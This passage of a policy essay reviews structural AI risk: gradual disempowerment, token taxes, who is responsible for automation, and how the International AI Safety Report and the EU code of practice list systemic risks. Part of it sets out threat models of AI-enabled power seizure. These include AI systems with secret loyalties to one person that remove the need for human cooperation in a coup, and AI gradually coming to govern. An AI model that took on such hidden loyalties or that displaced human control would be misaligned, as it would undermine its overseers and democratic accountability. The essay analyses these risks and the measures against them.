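*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) discusses citizens rather than humanity, and proposes a tax on AI use (tokens are the small units of text that models process). It compares a state that lives on AI revenue with oil-funded "rentier states". It overstates the comparison by claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is false. Norway also has large oil revenues but has remained a democracy, probably because it built its institutions before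 it found oil. Norway's history still supports the paper's main advice, to pass the tax before governments lose the incentive to do so.

### Who decides, and who answers for it

Kulveit and colleagues write about companies that lobby and governments that stop listening. But they mostly describe "decision-makers at all levels" who face pressure to use fewer people, without saying which boards, investors or ministries could refuse. They explain why almost anyone in these positions might automate, but say much less about who benefits when they do.

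*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a risk model that draws on the gradual disempowerment scenario, goes further in this direction. It labels gradual loss of control "unintentional", and one step in its causal pathway is "AI displaces human labour". Probably nobody intends the final outcome, but an employer who replaces a department with software intends that replacement, and the investors who asked for lower costs may intend it too. "Reckless" or "negligent" would often describe their part in the outcome better.

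Kasirzadeh comes closer to naming those responsible. In her 2040 scenario, a handful of technology conglomerates control the most capable AI, and the richest 0.1 percent own more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. A universal basic income fails partly because corporations resist the taxes needed to pay for it. Her main remedy for accumulative risk, though, is a network of oversight bodies that would watch different sectors and share data, as financial regulators do. Better monitoring would help governments see the danger but would not by itself overcome the corporate resistance she describes. Kilian's definition raises the question of who holds power, but his research programme of mapping, simulation and gaming mainly serves policymakers and national security officials.

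In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar name heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as people who could use AI to seize power. In the past, anyone planning a coup needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and the coup could fail if enough of them refused. Someone with AI systems loyal to them personally, or with sole access to the most capable ones, might not need that cooperation.

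This is the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which power no longer depends on human consent, except that here someone is identified as using it. That makes it easier to assign duties. Developers should check their models for secret loyalties and let outsiders audit them, governments should require military AI to obey the law, and no single person should control access to the strongest systems. However, a company that automates, lobbies and grows dominant without breaking any rule is not staging a coup. Davidson recognises that economic change could concentrate power without anyone deliberately seizing it. An account that holds people responsible for that would have to combine the coup report's named actors with the everyday decisions in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

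### Whether ownership and pace are open to choice

The most detailed constructivist criticism is in *Why do we need social singularity?* by Petr Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences. He calls both Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's scenarios largely deterministic. He says they include feedback that makes the danger worse but not feedback that slows it, and portray people as onlookers. Past technological changes provoked organised resistance, from English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12 to American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. He also expects different results in different places, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions.

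Jedlička also rejects Dafoe's image of competition forcing people through an open door. Following the historian Alex Roland, he says people decide whether to go through. He thinks mere anticipation of superhuman AI could cause a conflict large enough to redirect its development, which he calls a "social singularity".

The criticism is only partly fair. In Kasirzadeh's account, citizens resist surveillance and governments respond with more of it, and her diagram allows for local recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss rebellion, but expect AI-run security forces to contain it. They all consider resistance and predict that it will fail, but that prediction needs evidence about particular societies, and they give little detailed evidence of this kind.

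Jedlička's examples don't settle the matter either. He concedes that machine-breaking often had only a brief effect. The screenwriters won limits on how studios may use AI, but they did so by withholding work the studios needed, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of leverage. If both sides are right, resistance has the best chance while employers still need people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that there will be such a period, because workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. Davidson takes the slow pace as a reason to leave much of the work until the problem develops, when people will understand it better and have stronger AI to help them. But by then they may have less power to insist on a solution.

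Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject much of the forecast in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish the invention of AI methods from their spread through the economy, and expect the spread to take decades. Organisations have to change their procedures, retrain staff and satisfy safety rules before they can rely on a new tool. Factory owners, for instance, gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings and production lines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many people to move into supervising AI, and explicitly reject technological determinism.

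Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends more on slow adoption than on weak machines, so the rapid progress in AI's abilities since 2025 does not refute it. Some companies have adopted AI quickly; Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of its codebase in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026). But a software company that builds the tool faces fewer obstacles to adopting it than a hospital or a court. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about job losses, inequality and concentrated power, and think these harms matter more if AI is a normal technology. They and Kulveit's group mainly disagree about whether people will keep enough control to deal with these harms.

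Kulveit and colleagues treat the pace of adoption and the distribution of income as partly open to choice, since they propose human oversight, taxes and limits on AI. They pay more attention to what property AI systems may hold than to who may own the systems. A constructivist would want to discuss public ownership, workers' rights to approve automation, and the breakup of dominant companies before accepting that competition leaves so few ways to avoid disempowerment.

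### The November 2026 dispute

In November 2026 AI leaders argued in public about whether people should hand decisions to AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, give authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, rejected a "handover" of society. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

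Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it drive a car or design a cancer drug. According to Ya Libnan, he also said it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI to limit job disruption. The Straits Times noted that he did not address his earlier remarks.

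These executives at least described the handover as something people could accept or refuse, and Amodei described the pace of deployment the same way. Their companies also compete, so each had a commercial reason to sound more trustworthy than the others. Politicians have joined in too. Mills quoted Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, as saying that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity and not to robots, an early sign of the political reaction that Jedlička expects.

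*Gradual Disempowerment* gives a reason to doubt that Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks will hold. Officials might ask AI for advice on a law, then have it write the law, and later let it apply the law to individual cases. Each step looks like a task, so AI could end up governing without anyone voting for it. Davidson's criticism also applies to Wang and Altman, because they could keep humans in control of AI and still leave that control to a few people at companies like their own.

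## How two official documents turn social causes into listed risks

A theorist can describe a harm that nobody in particular causes, such as gradual disempowerment, but a government that wants to prevent it has to tell somebody to act, and it usually starts by putting the harm on a list. Two official documents contain such lists. The International AI Safety Report summarises scientific evidence for governments and has no legal force. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks, like those behind chatbots) sets out how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act. If critics are right that calling something a risk settles political questions in advance, signs of this should appear in what these lists leave out and in what companies then have to do.

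### Six systemic risks in 2025 and two in 2026

Countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, asked for the safety report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. Dobbe (2025) sets out the edition's three groups of risks in a response to it, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*.

| Group | Risks in the 2025 edition |
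| --- | --- |
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyberattacks; biological and chemical attacks |
| Malfunctions | Unreliability; bias; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour markets; the global divide in AI research; market concentration and single points of failure; the environment; privacy; copyright |

Malicious use and malfunctions are close to the older categories of misuse and accident. Bengio and his co-authors use "systemic" for risks that come with the widespread deployment of general-purpose AI, so the systemic category covers social effects regardless of their cause. They discuss competition between developers under risk management rather than in the list of risks, as a pressure that leads companies to give safety a low priority. They therefore treat competition as something that makes the listed harms harder to prevent,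 much as *The AI Risk Spectrum* does.

The 2026 edition has only two systemic headings, labour market impacts and risks to human autonomy, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The autonomy heading is new and covers, for example, how relying on AI may change the way people practise and keep their skills. The global research divide, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright no longer have systemic headings, though the experts may still discuss them elsewhere in the report. Market concentration and energy use are very unlikely to have stopped mattering within a year, so the change probably reflects a decision about scope.

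The headings on who develops AI and who dominates the market are gone, and the two that remain describe what happens to workers and users. On labour, the experts found no significant effect on overall employment so far, but less demand for easily replaced work such as translation. This is useful evidence about how many jobs there are, but not about who decided to automate them or who gained.

According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the experts had full discretion over its contents. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in *International AI safety report 2026* that the experts made no specific policy recommendations. But a list of risks can still influence policy, because other people cite it when they write rules.

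### Why Dobbe thinks safety belongs to the whole system

Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, responded to the 2025 edition about a week after it appeared. He works in system safety, a tradition that also informs Kroll and colleagues' account of accidents, and he takes much of his argument from Nancy Leveson, one of the field's pioneers.

Dobbe objects that Bengio and his co-authors mostly treat safety as something engineers can build into a model. Their glossary defines a system as one or more AI models combined with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. This definition leaves out the people who operate the system and the rules they work under. The glossary defines safety as avoiding harmful outputs, but Dobbe answers that claims about software safety are meaningless without the context in which people use the software.

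The risk a model poses depends partly on where it is used. Suppose a model recommends the wrong dose of a drug once in every 100 cases. In one hospital, nurses have time to check and catch 95 percent of the errors, so one patient in 2,000 gets a wrong dose. In another, overworked nurses catch half, so one patient in 200 does. Testing the model alone could not reveal this tenfold difference in risk, because both hospitals use the same model.

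Dobbe therefore treats reliability, but not safety, as a property that a component can have. Weather forecasts in aviation are often wrong, but flying is safe because crews get live measurements and train for sudden changes. Accurate facial recognition, on the other hand, can reliably help a malicious user persecute a minority. The facial recognition example is a weaker criticism of the safety report, which covers malicious use as a separate group of risks.

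Dobbe also objects to the report's description of malfunctions as a source of harm that users did not intend, and asks whose intentions matter. A user may have no way of knowing that a model fails in certain situations, but a developer who knows about these failures can foresee the harm and should be responsible for preventing it. Otherwise the user may take the blame, as Vasquez did after the Tempe crash.

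The experts concluded that no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs. This supports Dobbe, since a developer can hardly claim to be surprised by such an output. Still, a harm can be both foreseeable and unintended, and the experts could have called a developer's part in it reckless or negligent without treating careless developers as malicious.

The text supports Dobbe on definitions and emphasis, but it also contains much of a reply to him. Bengio and his co-authors recommend system safety methods, which they define as covering organisational structures and human factors. They warn that tests miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. Dobbe acknowledges the recommendation but complains that it did not reach the executive summary. So the experts recognised the importance of organisations but then defined safety in a way that leaves them out.

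Dobbe's position is too strong for some dangers. A model that can't help design a pathogen can't do so for any user, so testing the model alone can settle whether it poses that danger. Also, nobody could inspect every product that companies build on a popular model. Dobbe, who calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, takes this as a reason to avoid general-purpose AI in many safety-critical settings and build simpler systems there.

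Dobbe also criticises "safety" as a policy word. Officials have made it the central value in AI governance, and the AI Act relies heavily on product safety standards, although its stated aims include fundamental rights and the environment. He argues that such standards favour technical measures, and that large companies would benefit from a single standard for certifying their models everywhere. But he hopes that system safety methods can promote fairness, justice and privacy. Using them this way would bring more people and institutions into the analysis and give safety experts a say over questions of justice.

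His most constructivist point, made in only a few lines, is that the experts list risks without discussing how complete the list is or how they chose and negotiated what went on it. The shorter 2026 list makes these questions more pressing.

### What EU law means by a systemic risk

The AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense. Article 3(65) requires the risk to be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale from the model to the products and services that other companies build on it.

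Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations of computing. It would take 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 29 days to reach that threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance because a great many people use it. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, give the example of R1, which fell below the threshold according to its maker, the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Commission could still have designated it.

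The two documents sort the same harms differently. Help with a biological weapon counts as malicious use in the safety report and as a systemic risk in EU law. Market concentration was a systemic risk in the 2025 report, but it counts as one in EU law only if somebody can connect it to what the most advanced models can do.

This condition can exclude a harm because older models cause it too. Suppose an advanced model and an older one each screen ten million job applications and wrongly reject 1 percent of them because of the applicant's dialect. Each model has wronged 100,000 people, so the harm isn't specific to advanced capabilities.

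The Center for Democracy and Technology, a rights group, criticised this narrow reading in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It pointed out that a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, mentions bias, discrimination and privacy. It also cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better but could become more prejudiced against its speakers, which would link the prejudice to the models' capabilities. The words "specific to" support the narrow reading, but the recital suggests that legislators expected discrimination to count.

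### How the list changed from draft to draft

The Commission's AI Office picked independent experts to lead the writing of the code. They published three drafts and a final text in eight months.

| Version | Risks every signatory had to assess | Other risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks; weapons of mass destruction; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Signatories could add others, such as risks to privacy or human agency |
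| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyberattacks; weapons of mass destruction; loss of human oversight, including automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | Signatories had to consider others, such as risks to privacy or human agency |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks; weapons of mass destruction; loss of control; manipulation | Optional, including discrimination, privacy and democratic processes |
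| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | Signatories must consider others, including discrimination, economic security and concentration of power |

Discrimination was dropped from the compulsory list in March 2025 and never restored. CDT, a critic of the third draft, wrote inaccurately that it omitted environmental risks altogether. The optional list that Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues quote includes them.

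The final text partly addressed the critics' objections. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) no longer treats the other risks as optional. A company has to draw on the Code's examples when it lists possible risks, and then decide which of these are systemic. The essential tests are those in the Act's definition. The examples include concentration of power, which is a gain for anyone who takes the structural view. They leave out human agency, which the first two drafts mentioned, although the safety report made human autonomy one of its two headings for systemic risks the following year.

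The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains how the drafters chose its risks. Besides applying the legal definition, they asked whether major international documents recognised the risk, whether existing work had shown that people could assess it, and whether a model provider could assess it meaningfully. They accepted that a provider might sometimes be able to assess a risk but not reduce it.

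One of the international documents they named was the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio chaired the report and one of the code's working groups, and Daniel Privitera also worked on both documents. The overlap is unsurprising in a small field, but it means that one expert list helped to justify another. Among the critics who also used the report this way, CDT cited the 2025 edition to argue that privacy and the environment belonged in the code. It would find less support in the 2026 edition's systemic headings.

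A less visible edit matters more for structural risk. The first draft described several dimensions on which risks could differ, such as whether a risk built up gradually, involved feedback loops, or had no clear actor behind it. Later drafts instead emphasised speed, chain reactions, irreversibility and the power of a few people or events to cause great harm. In the final text these features only contribute to the judgement and are not required, but they fit an engineered pandemic much better than a slow loss of influence. The change made the code less suited to gradual disempowerment without anyone having to argue that it was unimportant.

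### Who took part and who had leverage

Few technical rules get as much public scrutiny as the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) reports that around 1,000 stakeholders took part. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), by Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, reports 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The drafters published each version and explained many of their changes.

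Companies that make the models also had their own workshops with the drafters. Civil society groups had at least one, in March 2025. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that a participant there spoke of the need to reduce requirements on AI companies so that Europe wouldn't miss out on innovation, and they concluded that the process was buckling under corporate pressure. In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), other groups protested to the Commission that the third draft had made measures against child sexual abuse material voluntary, as well as those on fundamental rights.

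The companies weren't satisfied either, though they didn't all want the same thing. The law firm Slaughter and May reported in *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally* that several large providers had said they would not sign an earlier version. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a comment on the first draft, warned that the chosen risks would draw effort away from better-documented ones, and objected to assessing models without considering context. Hugging Face still objected to the choice of risks in the third draft.

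The number of participants is a poor measure of their influence. Signing the code is voluntary, and the code would achieve little without the main companies, so a large company can threaten to stay out in a way that a rights group cannot. The Commission also has some leverage, because companies that don't sign must prove their compliance another way, and it could have imposed common rules if the code had failed. Discrimination became an optional risk in the code after companies had threatened not to sign, which is consistent with the charge of corporate pressure. The drafters' narrow reading of the law would explain the change equally well.

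After the final text came out, the civil society group WITNESS wrote in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* that the text was more balanced than the drafts. The group was still concerned that the drafters had put private-sector interests ahead of requests for stronger rights protections.

Some choices came before any of these consultations. In November 2023, the governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the underlying models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation". Codes of practice then entered the Act during closed negotiations between the EU institutions. The 1,000 participants could debate what was on the list, but not whether companies should help write it.

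### Turning concentration of power into a property of a model

Under the final code, a company that identifies a systemic risk has to describe how the harm might happen, test its model, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must add safety or security measures and assess the risk again. This works well for cyberattacks, because a company can measure whether its model breaks into a test network, train it to refuse, and measure again.

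The meaning of "concentration of power" has to change to fit the same procedure. A company can test whether its model would help a general plan a coup, and can train it not to. But it can't test a model for monopoly, as the companies' own safety frameworks already showed, and no safeguard inside a model would create another competitor. A company can therefore handle the version of the risk that involves a malicious user, while the version that depends on ownership, contracts and the price of computing power is likely to be left out, even though both have the same name on the list.

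Unemployment is even harder to address, because the harm comes from the capability customers pay for. The better a model does an accountant's work, the more it threatens accountants' jobs, so the only way to reduce that risk by changing the model is to make it worse at accounting. Retraining workers, taxes or a union's right to negotiate over automation might help, but a model provider controls none of them.

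Samwald and colleagues list 37 possible sources of systemic risk, from hacking ability to the number of users. The list is open-ended, but it doesn't include competition between providers. They do suggest market analyses, such as comparing what rival models can do. They also ask companies to consider a model's context, including the surrounding software and available computing power. This answers only part of Dobbe's complaint, because he counts the people who use the system as part of its context.

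The code handles causes inside a company better. Signatories must assign responsibility for risks, promote a healthy risk culture and report serious incidents. Uber had no formal safety plan when its car killed Elaine Herzberg, and rules like these would have required one. The code can address these causes because a company can change its own management.

### Enforceable duties and political questions

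Regulators have a good reason to prefer risks that a provider can control. A legal duty needs someone who can carry it out and a way to check whether they did. No company could show that it had kept unemployment at an acceptable level, and a court could hardly punish it for decisions that thousands of employers made. The drafters also wanted measures specific enough that companies would know how to comply.

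The drafters of the third version added that other laws were better suited to the optional risks. CDT checked the laws they named and found gaps in each:

| Law | What it covers | Gap, according to CDT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other parts of the AI Act | Mainly AI systems, especially high-risk ones | A product built on a powerful model may fall outside the regulated categories |
| General Data Protection Regulation | Personal data | How it applies to AI models is still under discussion, case by case |
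| Digital Services Act | Risk assessments by online platforms and search engines with 45 million or more monthly EU users | Many model providers don't run one |
| Digital Markets Act | Designated "gatekeeper" companies | Not every provider is one, and the law requires no assessment of fundamental rights |

CDT's objections concern rights more than jobs or market power, and they don't refute the regulators' principle, since legislators could fix gaps in other laws by amending those laws. But the principle justifies leaving a harm out of the code only if another law actually covers it. Otherwise nobody is required to address the harm, and the decision to leave it that way looks like a technical matter of scope.

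The rights groups said little about one drawback of putting a harm on the compulsory list. Each company that signs the code sets its own criteria for an acceptable level of systemic risk and has to justify them. CDT welcomed a similar system in the third draft because companies would have to define a level they considered unacceptable. But if this were applied to discrimination, a company would decide how much of it to accept, even though someone who suffers illegal discrimination has a legal claim however rarely it happens. This is close to what Winner feared when he warned people against letting others describe their injuries as risks.

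Lawmakers could also impose a duty directly instead of listing a risk, as they did for copyright. The 2025 safety report listed copyright infringement among its systemic risks, but the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a policy for complying with copyright law, and the code has a separate chapter on it. This duty applies without anyone first estimating the probability of harm to novelists. Rightsholders still found the code's third draft too weak. One industry group told Euronews (2025) that "best efforts" were not enough, because copyright law requires companies to obtain lawful access. Rightsholders could dispute what companies owed them, but the Act created no comparable duty to workers worried about automation.
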